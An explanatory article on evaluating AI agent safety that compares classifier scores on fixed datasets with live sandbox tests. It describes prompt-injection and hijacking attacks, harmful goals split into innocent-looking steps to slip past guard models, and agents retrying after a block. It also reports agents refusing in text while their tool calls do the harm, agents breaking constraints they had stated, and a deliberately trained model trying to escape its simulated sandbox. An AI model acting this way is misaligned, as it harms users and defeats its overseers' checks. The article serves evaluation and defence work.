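# Reporting classifier results and live sandbox tests together in AI agent safety evaluations

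## Two ways of testing an agent's safety

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account, over several steps. A chatbot returns text, whereas an agent can delete a file or send a payment, so safety evaluators need to know what an agent does as well as what it writes. They test agents in two main ways. In an offline test, they use a fixed set of recorded or written examples, each with a label such as safe or unsafe, and don't run an agent. They count how often a classifier (a model or rule that assigns such labels) gives the same label. In a live test, they run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its actions cannot affect real systems, and record what it does and what changes as a result.

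Some evaluations use both methods. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested safety checkers on 324 human-labelled single actions, then used the best of them to monitor an agent on 45 desktop tasks. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts offline replay of known failures and sandboxed execution at separate stages of a release process, with replay first because it is the quickest to repeat.

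An agent works in a loop. The model emits a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command in the shell". The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the output, which the model uses to produce its next call. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory, retry rules and logging. The trajectory is the full record of one run's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to running AI evaluations, leaves agents to other documents because agents raise extra questions about reliability, harness design and sandbox configuration.

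A guardrail is a component that checks an agent's inputs or proposed actions and can block them. Many guardrails contain a classifier, which is one reason classifier scores appear in agent evaluations.

### One action, tested twice

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Local branches exist only on the user's machine, while remote branches sit on a shared server, where colleagues may still need them. The agent lists the remote branches and proposes to delete those that match a pattern. This case is adapted from an incident log at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as an example of what the guardrail in Claude Code, its coding agent, should block. The request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local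 branches.

In an offline test, this case is one row in a dataset. In OSGuard's format, a row is *x* = (*u*, *s*, *a*), where *u* is the user's instruction, *s* is the state of the screen just before the action and *a* is the proposed action. Each row also has a reference label of allowed, unrelated (off the task but harmless) or unsafe. Human annotators chose the label using exactly the information the guardrail receives. For the branches, *u* is the user's request, *a* is the delete command and the label is "unsafe", and the classifier's answer is scored as right or wrong.

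Someone had to decide that the command was "unsafe", because the same command would be doing what the user asked if they had wanted the remote branches deleted. The row fixes that judgment in advance. It also takes as given that the agent proposes the deletion, whereas in a live test the agent may or may not propose it.

For the live test, evaluators set up a repository and a mock server, give the agent the request and let it run. The agent may never propose the deletion. It might ask which branches the user means, delete only the local ones, or fail to log in to the server and give up. Such a run doesn't show whether the guardrail would have caught the deletion. The agent may also act differently on a second run, so Anthropic recommends several trials of each task.

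The agent may also reach the same result with another tool, for instance by using the hosting service's web page instead of a shell command. Agents ordinarily substitute tools in this way. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools; the model edited files through the shell and came within one task of its control runs on a set of 45. The choice of tool matters for a guardrail because some actions may not pass through it. A classifier's coverage is the share of an agent's unsafe actions that reach it. In Claude Code's auto mode, shell commands and web fetches go to the classifier, while file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without it. An offline test cannot measure coverage because it sends every row to the classifier.

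An offline test case ends when the classifier correctly labels an action "unsafe", but in a live test the agent receives the refusal and continues. Claude Code returns the denial with an instruction to find a safer path, and stops the model after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. OSGuard's harness allows two revised proposals after a blocked one, then ends the run and counts it as unsuccessful. After the classifier correctly blocks a branch deletion, the agent may therefore ask the user a sensible question or propose a narrower deletion that the guardrail allows, or the run may end with the job undone. Retries also reduce the effect of the classifier's mistakes, since Anthropic says that the agent usually needs one more attempt when an action is wrongly blocked.

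### The four outcomes of a classification

Each row of an offline test has one of four outcomes. The classifier can flag an unsafe row (a true positive) or let it through (a false negative), and it can flag a safe row (a false positive) or let it through (a true negative). Letting the branch deletion through would be a false negative.

Real counts make the derived measures easier to follow. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran an existing guardrail called DeAction, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside it, on their 324 actions. Annotators had labelled 128 of these unsafe and the other 196 allowed or unrelated. For the "unsafe" label, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan give DeAction a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.21, and only one set of whole numbers fits those figures:

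| | Flagged as unsafe | Not flagged as unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled unsafe | 27 (true positives) | 101 (false negatives) | 128 |
| Labelled allowed or unrelated | 6 (false positives) | 190 (true negatives) | 196 |
| Total | 33 | 291 | 324 |

- Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the classifier catches: 27 / 128, or 21%. The remaining 79% is the false-negative rate.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it wrongly flags: 6 / 196, or 3%.
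- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct: 27 / 33, or 82%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right: (27 + 190) / 324, or 67%.

Accuracy is the least informative of these metrics here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 60% (196 / 324) while catching no unsafe actions. Precision can also mislead. A plain prompted guardrail built on the same Claude model had lower precision than DeAction, at 0.77, but its recall was 0.48, so it caught more than twice as many unsafe actions. Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a classifier that flagged every action would reach 100%. Precision and accuracy also depend on the base rate, the share of cases that are unsafe, which is about 40% in OSGuard.

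OSGuard's live harness blocks an action if the guardrail labels it either unsafe or unrelated. Some of the 101 misses in the table may be unsafe actions that DeAction labelled unrelated, and the harness would still have blocked those in a live run. The number of actions labelled correctly can therefore differ from the number blocked, even on the same rows.

### What a live test counts

Live tests usually count runs, each of which may contain dozens of actions. Tests of hijacking commonly measure the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, hides an attacker's instruction in a tool's output while the agent works on a legitimate task in a simulated bank, office, travel service or Slack workspace. The version that *SecOPD* (2026) describes has 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks. AgentDojo scores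 the two tasks in each pair separately, so one run can count as a success for both the user and the attacker.

Evaluators choose what counts as a successful attack. The strict rule in *Render Before Reading* (2026) requires the agent to complete the attacker's goal with the right details, so a transfer to the wrong account does not count. The relaxed rule also counts attempts, so the same runs can produce two different attack success rates.

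Nobody attacked the agent in the branch example, so an attack success rate would not reflect the loss. OSGuard's measures suit such cases better. They divide runs that achieve the user's goal into safe successes, which violate no safety condition, and unsafe completions, which violate at least one. If the agent deletes the old local branches and leaves the shared server untouched, the run is a safe success. If it also deletes a colleague's work, the run is an unsafe completion, even though a benchmark that checked only for the clean-up would record a pass. OSGuard classifies each run by the state of the system afterwards.

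The two rates need not add up to 100%. Neither group includes an agent that gives up, or one that deletes the colleague's branch and then crashes before it finishes the clean-up. A report therefore has to count harm without completion separately, or the figures will omit it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks with a hidden hazard, sorts runs more finely, into harmful, stopped, remediated (the agent chose a safe alternative) and incomplete. GPT-6.1-sol at high reasoning effort carried out only 0.2% of the harms, but in 93% of those runs it looped until it hit the step limit. Similarly, in *Render Before Reading*, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default prompt, but it was often putting off financial actions that the user had left vague. A low rate of harm is hard to interpret without the safe-success rate.

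### Three roles for a classifier

Part of the difficulty in reading these numbers together is that "classifier" can refer to three different things in an agent evaluation.

The classifier can be the guardrail under test, placed between the agent and its tools, as in Claude Code. Its recall is then the share of unsafe actions reaching it that it would flag. An offline score is directly relevant to this role, within the limits of coverage and retries.

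Evaluators can use a classifier result as a stand-in for the agent's own safety. They give recorded situations to the model that drives the agent, ask it which ones are unsafe, and treat a high score as a sign that the model would behave well in them. SEAM tests that inference directly. In one of its tasks, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Zhou and colleagues showed models the pages of such tasks without running them as agents, and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models answered STOP on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the matching harmless ones, which are good recall and false-positive rates for an offline test. When they acted as agents on the same pages, they carried out 18–51% of the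 harms, and they had answered STOP to 81–89% of the harms they carried out.

Some of that gap may arise because the question shows the model all the relevant pages at once, while an agent sees them several screens apart. The gap is also probably smaller for some models, since the Claude and GPT models in SEAM carried out 3.6% of the harms or fewer. Still, there is evidence that judging and acting depend on partly separate processes inside a model. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of three open-weight models. A change that reliably pushed a model towards the answer BLOCK had little effect on which tool call it preferred. The effect was only 1% to 4% of that of an equally strong change derived from the action choice itself. They measured preference from the probabilities that the models gave to a fixed list of calls, not in a live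 test, but the result is evidence against using a model's score as a judge to measure how safely it acts.

Finally, a classifier can be the grader, which decides after a live run whether the run was safe. Not all graders are classifiers; SEAM, for example, reads outcomes from server logs. When the grader is a model, its errors directly affect the live result. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) compared model graders with human annotators and found that the models often missed unsafe behaviour that the agent never put into words, such as making the tool calls for a harmful request without agreeing to it. The models also mistook failed logins and tool errors for task failures. Qi and colleagues accordingly advise evaluators to treat such graders as measuring instruments and calibrate them against human labels.

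The same mistake has different consequences in each role. If a guardrail misses the branch deletion, the branches are gone. If a stand-in misses it, the model has failed a question about branches, but evaluators still don't know what it would do with a real request. If a grader misses it, the branches are gone and the report lists the run as safe. Evaluators sometimes have one model fill two of these roles. A model used as both guardrail and grader may miss the same actions in both roles, which would hide the failures the live test was meant to find.

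A recall of 95% on a dataset and an unsafe-completion rate of 5% in a sandbox measure different things, although they can look equivalent. The first is a percentage of labelled actions, and the second is a percentage of runs. Inferring from either one that a deployment is safe requires several further claims. What conclusions can a report support when it includes both?

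## Classifier results on fixed datasets

A guardrail's offline score depends on the dataset as well as on the guardrail. One widely used guardrail catches 46% of the unsafe cases in one dataset and 7% in another. The people who build a dataset choose where its examples come from, who labels them, how much of a run each label covers and how many of the examples are unsafe.

### Where the examples come from

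The most realistic examples come from real use, like the branch deletion in Anthropic's incident log. Real traffic also has the right mix of safe and unsafe actions, but the unsafe ones are rare and someone has to find them. So evaluators often start from recorded test runs or have language models write the cases.

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on an existing test of tool use and kept only the runs in which every call was correct. A program then checked at each step whether a given kind of fault could plausibly occur there, inserted it if so, and cut the recording off at that point. One edit makes the agent pass an API key (a password for software) to a weather tool that doesn't need it. The edit determines the label, so nobody has to judge the case afterwards. The dataset has 90 edited recordings for each of 12 kinds of fault and uses unedited runs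 as the safe cases.

Getting these exact labels limits the faults to ones a program can insert, and most people would not call several of the 12 unsafe. One is a tool description that no longer states what type of value an argument takes. Another is an optional argument that the user didn't ask for. A guardrail that lets these through counts as having missed an unsafe trace.

Language models can also write whole trajectories. *AgentDoG* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a guardrail of the same name, uses a dataset of this kind, ATBench. A planning model receives a type of risk, a set of tools, and a decision on whether the agent in the story will fall for the risk or deal with it. Other models then write the user's request, the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs, so no tool ever runs. ATBench has 250 safe and 250 unsafe trajectories, averaging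 about nine turns each.

Written cases can cover any category, but they share patterns from the process that produced them. AgentDoG's training data came from the same process as ATBench but used different tools. The smallest version of AgentDoG was trained from the general model Qwen3-4B, so the two can be compared to measure the effect of training. Training raised accuracy by 31 percentage points on ATBench, and by 23 and 20 points on R-Judge and ASSE-Safety, two datasets from other groups. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar data, but some of the gain on ATBench probably comes from familiarity with how its cases are written.

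The source of a dataset's examples can also reveal their labels. In OSGuard, 107 of the 128 unsafe actions came from a model asked to start a different task halfway through a run, and none of the 80 allowed actions did. A guardrail can classify many of those actions correctly just by detecting the change of task.

### Who labels them, and what a label covers

When annotators see information that the guardrail isn't given, such as how the run ended, some of the guardrail's "misses" are cases it had no way to detect. OSGuard avoids this by giving both the same information.

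ATBench first had four models label all 500 trajectories, and they disagreed on 227. Two human experts reviewed each of those, and a third settled disputes. People also checked a random 20% of the 273 unanimous cases and confirmed every label in that sample. The process was fairly careful, but three of the four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and QwQ-32B) were also tested as classifiers, so their scores partly measure agreement with their own earlier labels.

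Four strong models disagreed on whether a trajectory was unsafe in 45% of cases, so a difference of a few points of accuracy between two guardrails may reflect how the annotators settled the hard cases.

Labels also differ in how much they cover. OSGuard labels single actions, and so does the benchmark in *ToolSafe* (2026), a paper on checking each tool call before it runs. ATBench labels whole trajectories, under the rule that a trajectory is unsafe if at least one step in it is unsafe:

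*y* = unsafe ⇔ there is a step *i* for which Unsafe(*tᵢ*) is true

Here *tᵢ* is an action and the output it returned. An agent that refuses a malicious instruction has a safe trajectory.

A classifier that receives a finished trajectory reviews the agent's actions when it is too late to change them. TraceSafe's recordings are cut off early, so a classifier tested on them is closer to a guardrail that has to decide before a tool call goes through. Recall measured in one setting doesn't carry over to the other.

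Some classifiers cannot take in a whole trajectory, so evaluators have to classify it in parts and combine the results. AgentDoG tested ShieldGemma, a Google guardrail with a short context window, by giving it one segment of each trajectory at a time and counting the trajectory as unsafe if it flagged any segment.

Flagging a run whenever any of its segments is flagged raises the false positive rate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of safe segments, and its errors are independent. A safe run of nine segments then has a 1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 9% chance of at least one flag, and a safe run of 50 segments has a 40% chance. In practice errors tend to cluster, so the true figures would be lower, but still well above 1%.

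ShieldGemma had the opposite problem, as its two versions caught about 3% of ATBench's unsafe trajectories. The procedure may explain part of this, because only segments that began with a user's message counted towards the verdict. That excluded the agent's responses to tool output, where much of the harm in a tool-heavy run happens.

### The threshold

Many classifiers produce a score and flag whatever reaches a threshold. In the notation of Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mathematical study of guardrails, the classifier gives a score *s* to a proposed action and flags it if *s* ≥ θ. That yields two error rates:

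- the false-positive rate, α(θ) = P(*s* ≥ θ | the action is safe)
- the miss rate, β(θ) = P(*s* < θ | the action is unsafe), which is one minus recall

Raising the threshold θ lowers α and raises β, so each classifier has a curve of possible results, and a published recall is one point on that curve. If two guardrails are compared by recall alone, the difference can reflect only where their thresholds were set.

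The curve also has a lower limit. For any given miss rate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma (a standard result in statistics) identifies the decision rule with the fewest false positives, and Ray points out that no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can do better. A classifier with more information can. For example, a guardrail that receives only the words "delete these remote branches" lacks the information to classify the request reliably, whereas one that can also look up who last worked on the branches may have enough.

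Developers sometimes use labelled unsafe examples to choose a threshold θ that guarantees the miss rate on new unsafe actions will stay, on average, below some limit. The guarantee holds only if the new actions are statistically similar to the labelled ones, and an attacker can break that condition by rewording an action. It also doesn't ensure that the guardrail is useful, because a guardrail that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero.

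A general model prompted to answer "safe" or "unsafe" has no visible threshold, but changing the wording of the prompt can have a similar effect to moving one. Chen and colleagues tried several wordings. When they asked GPT-5 mini for a plain safe-or-unsafe verdict, it flagged at least 79% of the traces in every fault category, but also 83% of the harmless ones. When they asked it to choose between "benign" and four types of fault, it flagged only 12.5% of the harmless traces, but named the right type less than 20% of the time in 11 of the 12 categories. This looks much like the effect of moving a threshold. The same change improved Qwen3-14B's results, reducing its false-positive rate from 86% to 16% while it named the right type of fault for 83% of the unsafe traces. The prompt is part of what these tests measure, so a result for "GPT-5 mini as a guardrail" means little unless the prompt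 is reported with it.

### Base rates

Even a classifier with excellent error rates can produce mostly false alarms when unsafe actions are rare. Take a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and suppose that one action in 1,000 is unsafe. Here is how the classifier would do on a balanced test set and then in deployment:

| | Balanced test set | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 100,000 |
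| Unsafe cases | 500 | 100 |
| Unsafe cases caught | 450 | 90 |
| Safe cases | 500 | 99,900 |
| Safe cases wrongly flagged | 5 | 999 |
| Precision | 450 / 455 = 99% | 90 / 1,089 = 8% |

Nothing about the classifier has changed between the two columns. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *p*:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is small, safe cases far outnumber unsafe ones, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. In this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be correct.

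AgentDoG's smallest version has a precision of 90.5% and a recall of 95.6% on ATBench. The dataset has 250 unsafe and 250 safe trajectories, so the model caught 239 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 25 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 10%. If only one trajectory in 1,000 were unsafe, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 1%.

This probably underrates AgentDoG. ATBench's safe trajectories are designed to have an agent encounter a risk and handle it well, which makes them much easier to mistake for unsafe ones than routine file edits would be. But ATBench has only 250 safe cases, so a single wrong flag produces a false-positive rate of 0.4%. The dataset is therefore too small to measure a rate of 0.09%, even before accounting for sampling error.

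Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a person has to review each one, they read about 12 cases for every real problem. If the guardrail just returns a refusal and the agent tries another way, 999 wrong blocks in 100,000 actions may be tolerable. A flag still raises the chance that an action is unsafe from 0.1% to 8%. Readers need the recall, the false-positive rate and a realistic base rate to judge these tradeoffs, because precision on a balanced set overstates precision when unsafe actions are rare.

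### The same guardrail on different datasets

Llama-Guard-3-8B is an open-weight classifier from Meta, and several groups have used it as a baseline. The first models in its family were trained to classify chat prompts and responses. The first three rows below come from *AgentDoG*.

| Dataset | What the classifier labels | Unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Records of agent runs | 46% |
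| ASSE-Safety | Agent runs with accidental harm | 25% |
| ATBench | Model-written agent runs | 7% |
| AgentHazard | The steps of a task, without a run | 27% |
| TraceSafe | Edited runs, cut off at the fault | 0% to 100%, depending on the fault |

In broad terms, the classifier does not transfer well to agents, but the datasets also test for different things. Llama Guard was trained to recognise harmful content, and "delete these remote branches" contains none. It raised no false alarms on ATBench, so it detected little because few things in the trajectories matched the harm it was trained to recognise, not because it misread them.

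Different definitions may also explain part of the low score of DeAction, the guardrail that caught 21% of OSGuard's unsafe actions. Its developers introduced it with their own benchmark, MisActBench, which sorts actions into aligned and misaligned and counts harmless off-task steps as misaligned. OSGuard puts those steps in a separate category from unsafe actions. Some of the drop when any guardrail is tested on another benchmark may come from such differences, so people choosing a guardrail can't use its score on its developers' benchmark to predict how it will do under their own definition.

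*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,653 tasks in which a harmful goal is spread over several steps, each of which looks like routine debugging or maintenance. Feng and colleagues gave the text of these steps to four guard models, with no agent involved, starting with the first step and adding one at a time. On the first step alone, no guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks. With all the steps, Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 27%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard, a guardrail from Alibaba's Qwen team, flagged 15% to 17%. The largest Qwen3Guard has over ten times as many parameters as the smallest, so Feng and colleagues suspect that the limit is training data rather than model size.

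Every task in this test was harmful, so it gives no false-positive rate. The figures also don't show what the same guards would catch if they were placed between an agent and its tools and received the actual commands. The result is evidence about screening a task before it starts, and it suggests that such screening catches only a minority of harm assembled in pieces.

TraceSafe offers some evidence on what makes a good guardrail for agents. Chen and colleagues tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guardrails, then compared their results with scores on other benchmarks. The strongest correlation, 0.79, was with a test of whether a model can describe structured data without making things up. Coding skill came next at 0.63. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) had a correlation of 0.05.

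TraceSafe attributes the weak correlation with jailbreak scores to the format of tool calls, which are mostly nested JSON. A model that can't follow the structure can't spot what is wrong inside it. That's plausible. Many of the faults in TraceSafe are also structural, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, so the dataset rewards skill at parsing more than a dataset of malicious but well-formed commands would. The sample is also small. Even if the comparison included all 20 systems, a measured correlation of 0.05 would be compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.5. The safest conclusion is that a good jailbreak score is no reason to expect a model to be a good agent guardrail.

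### What fixed datasets are good for

Offline tests are still needed, mainly because their cases stay the same. A developer who changes a guardrail's prompt can run both versions on identical rows and see which ones changed. Learning that the new version fixes 30 rows and breaks 4 is much clearer than comparing overall percentages from two separate samples. Ray, who compared 23 classifiers on one set of items, uses paired statistics for this reason. The AgentDoG team set the models' temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from their answers, so another group can repeat the test and expect nearly the same result.

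Fixed datasets also make larger tests practical. TraceSafe covers more than 1,000 traces, 20 systems and up to four forms of the question. Doing the same live would take tens of thousands of agent runs, and in many of them the agent would never make the mistake being tested. A fixed dataset can test the guardrail on every one of those mistakes.

Large labelled sets also let researchers break results down by category, which is often more useful than the total. On TraceSafe, Llama-Guard-3-8B caught every trace in which an agent shared a user's personal details unnecessarily, but only 2.4% of those in which a tool's output contained a planted instruction. A developer can see from these results what to fix, whereas an average of the 12 categories would make the guardrail look mediocre in all of them.

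Fixed datasets suit some parts of an agent's work better than others. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a search for data to test guardrails. Labelled examples of planted instructions were fairly easy to find, but labelled examples of tool calls were harder. Evaluators normally judge tool calls by running a model in an environment and checking whether it did the right thing, which doesn't produce labelled conversations.

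### Text answers and agent behaviour

The main objection to offline tests is to using them as a stand-in for the agent's own safety, and SEAM's results already cast doubt on that use. The same objection applies to the many safety tests that give a model a single prompt and count refusals. These tests measure what a model writes when someone asks about a danger, but an agent's safety depends on which tool calls it makes during a task, when nobody has asked about one.

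AgentHazard gives two more reasons for doubt. The first step of its tasks usually looks harmless, so a refusal test on that step alone gives the model little to refuse. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the IFlow harness, a grading model found harm in 23% of runs after the first step and 64% after the last.

The harness also affects how often attacks succeed. The same model on the same tasks had attack success rates of 58% in Claude Code, 64% in OpenClaw and 75% in IFlow. Another table in the paper gives 43%, 64% and 64%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both tables show a gap between harnesses. A refusal rate measured on the bare model is a single number, so it can't account for these differences.

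The best reply is that the objection doesn't apply to guardrails, whose job in deployment is also to read and label text. Chen and colleagues state that TraceSafe tests the guardrail, and they leave the agent's robustness to other benchmarks. They also argue that live benchmarks can't replace TraceSafe because they lack fixed traces with a label on the exact step that went wrong.

Static tests of the agent's own model are harder to justify, but a bad result is still useful. If a model approves the hot-tub booking with both pages in front of it, there is little reason to trust it when the pages are several screens apart. A good result rules out ignorance of the hazard as a cause of failure, but not other causes. Evaluators can also make the test more like live use by giving the model a recorded run and asking for its next tool call instead of its opinion, although this doesn't show what would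 happen after that call.

The reply on behalf of guardrails also has a limit, because the agent may react to being blocked. Ray argues that when a block changes what the agent proposes next, static scores are not enough in general to determine how the guarded system will behave. Suppose a guardrail has a recall of 90%, and an agent proposes to delete the remote branches. If the agent gives up after a refusal, the deletion gets through 10% of the time. If it tries two more unsafe variants, as OSGuard's harness would allow, and the guardrail's errors are independent, at least one of the three attempts gets through 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the time. If it asks the user which branches they meant, the refusal has solved the problem. The offline score is 90% in all three cases, so finding out which one applies requires running a real agent.

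## Live tests of agents in sandboxes

In the live test of the branch clean-up, at least one old remote branch has to hold a colleague's unmerged work. Otherwise, the agent could delete every branch and do no harm. The rest of the set-up, from the repository's initial state to the final check, also affects what the test can detect.

### The steps of a live test

Each run needs a fresh starting state. If a second run began where the first ended, the colleague's branch might already be gone, and a careless agent would have nothing left to delete. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of agent harnesses, therefore gives every run its own workspace, mock services and fake credentials.

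Evaluators then write the task and plant a hazard. In a hijacking test the hazard is an attacker's instruction, and in the branch test it is the colleague's unmerged work. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use online business software, defines each case in a file that contains a harmless user request, the services the agent may use, and descriptions of a successful attack and the finished task. The request must be plausible without revealing the attack.

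The tools an agent is given determine which harms it can cause. An agent whose account lacks permission to delete remote branches will never delete one, however careless the model is. HarnessRisk replaces email, payments and other outside services with local mock versions, and limits the tools and network access in each case.

Evaluators also decide whether to turn the guardrail off and measure what the model does in that harness, or leave it on and measure the whole guarded system, including how the agent reacts to a refusal.

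Every run has a limit on time or steps, so an agent stuck in a loop eventually stops. HarnessRisk allows 1,800 seconds per call to the harness. A tight limit can make an agent look safer than it is, because some runs will end before the agent reaches the dangerous step.

Repeated runs of a task are comparable only if the conditions stay the same. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes tests that fix the model, its decoding settings (which control the randomness of its output), the agent's configuration, the random seeds and the tools. It also recommends that reports include the agent's version, the list of tools and a hash of each prompt and policy. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone edits that text.

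The harness keeps a log during the run, and HarnessRisk exports the transcript, tool calls, workspace changes, state of the mock services and network traffic. It then applies fixed checks and a grading model, GPT-5.4, to this evidence to determine what happened.

### Checking the state or reading the transcript

In the branch test, a fixed check could compare the list of remote branches before and after the run. This takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it only catches the harm its author had in mind. If the agent kept the colleague's branch but overwrote its contents, the list would not change. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) describes the same weakness in an existing benchmark, where a check of one file path misses the stolen file if the agent saves it under another name.

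A grader that reads the transcript can recognise harm that nobody anticipated, but only if the transcript contains evidence of it. The agent's final reply is the weakest evidence. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing agents with simulated attacks, points out that a reply that seems to comply with an attacker doesn't establish that the action happened, and that the reply may omit real effects. TechInformed's *AI agents need security tests based on actions not answers* describes a paper on six frontier models, *Mind the GAP*, which observed models refusing a request in text while their tool calls carried it out.

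*trajectory-judge* (2026) measured how much a grader misses by reading only the final reply. It inserted faults into recorded runs without changing that reply. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged the faulty runs no more often than clean ones. A judge told to check every step flagged every faulty run and none of 100 clean runs. The test covered only two local models, and an 8-billion-parameter judge couldn't tell faulty runs from clean ones.

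Even a full transcript can make it look as if an agent took a required action when it did not. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes checks for agent tasks. In one customer-service task, the agent has to verify a customer's identity and log the verification. A coding agent working without the system's rules wrote a check that accepted either the log entry or a conversation in which the customer supplied identity details. That check still passed a run after the researchers had removed the logging call. The check written by Veritas required the database record.

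State checks can also be wrong, especially when their author has never seen the task done correctly. In one case from *VerifierBench* (2026), a model wrote a check without a usable end state to compare against, and the check rejected all nine correct runs. Another model carried out the task and recorded the end state before writing its check, which judged all 17 test runs correctly.

Setia and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They kept the judge model and the definition of harm fixed and changed only what the judge could read. One judge read the transcript. The other had read-only tools for inspecting the environment after the run, and never saw the transcript. Across three sets of tasks, both judges gave a verdict on 127 runs that had caused harm:

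| | Transcript judge found harm | Transcript judge missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| State judge found harm | 66 | 33 | 99 |
| State judge missed it | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 76 | 51 | 127 |

The state judge caught 78% of the harm and the transcript judge 60%. At least one of them caught 86%.

The transcript judge and the state judge missed different things. In one run the agent saved a decoy payment card in place of the user's, which appeared in the transcript as an ordinary write. The state judge missed runs in which an agent obeyed a planted instruction but left the environment unchanged. It also missed a deletion, because it couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A state judge in the branch test would have the same problem unless it could also see the starting list of branches.

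The state judge's higher recall came with more false alarms. Most of the harmless runs in this comparison came from OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks. Of its 86 harmless runs, the transcript judge wrongly flagged 6 and the state judge 14. Flagging a run whenever either judge does would give between 14 and 20 false alarms, or 16% to 23% of the harmless runs. The state judge also had no advantage in recall on OS-Harm, where it caught 64% of the harm and the transcript judge caught 67%. Human annotators had labelled those runs from the transcripts, which may have favoured the transcript judge.

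Setia and colleagues found that a single judge given both the transcript and access to the environment missed more harm than the state judge did. On OS-Harm it made 12.6 tool calls per run, compared with 24.1 for the state judge, so having the transcript apparently led it to inspect the environment less closely. Reaching a separate verdict from each kind of evidence and then combining the two worked better.

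### Real tools and simulated tools

An outcome check is limited by the state it inspects, and some tests have very little state. OpenAgentSafety gives agents real browsers, shells, file systems and messaging platforms inside a sandbox. Other benchmarks use mock services, which are ordinary programs with their own databases. A language model can also act as the tool, reading the agent's call and writing a plausible response.

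Tools simulated by a model are useful for studying behaviour that nobody should test on real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on tasks that allowed cheating. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems in security scenarios where another model simulated every tool response. Anthropic's production models didn't do this to the same degree in the same scenarios.

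A test of this kind measures what an agent attempts. It is much weaker evidence of what the agent would achieve, because the simulating model determines whether each attempt works. If the model returns "branch deleted", there is no repository to check. It may also list the same branch as present three steps later, so that the agent reacts to an inconsistency a real server wouldn't produce.

Mock services keep a consistent state and give evaluators more control than real ones. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues report a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore that used mostly local services. This let the testers set the dates in the data to match each scenario and keep the agents' mistakes away from real systems. They couldn't easily reproduce the messaging service Slack, so they connected to a real workspace. They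 also left irrelevant files and records in place, which made it possible to see whether an agent took more information than it needed.

### Attacks in REDAgentBench

*REDAgentBench* (2026) is a live benchmark of 1,661 attack cases on five sandboxed services: a workspace, email, a browser, banking and external files. It tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and three versions of Qwen, in the Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw harnesses. The average attack success rate was 65.69%, according to a summary on Daniel Vaughan's blog about Codex.

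That average depends on the mix of attacks. The attacker works through the user's request in 761 cases, through the agent platform in 500, and through tools or outside data in 400. A company whose agents take requests only from its own staff would care less about the first group, so it should want a separate rate for each group.

The result also depends on what evidence the evaluator has. Judging harm from transcripts alone gave rates 7.73 to 11.72 percentage points lower than checking the state of the environment. A benchmark that relied on transcripts would have made the same agents look considerably safer.

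The researchers also counted how often agents recognised a constraint and broke it anyway. In 17.92% of the confirmed harmful executions, the agent had already stated the constraint that applied, and in 5.48% it had acknowledged that the action was still prohibited. This happened most often in attacks through channels the agent is expected to trust, such as poisoned data sources.

These percentages are shares of the harmful executions, so they don't give the probability that an agent will break a constraint after stating it. Calculating that would also require the number of runs in which the agent stated the constraint and stopped. The 17.92% figure also doesn't measure how often the agents recognised the constraint they broke, since an agent can recognise a constraint without writing it down, as SEAM's results suggest.

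The figure is more directly useful to people who design guardrails, because a guardrail that checks for the agent's own stated doubts would have found them in fewer than one in five of these harmful executions.

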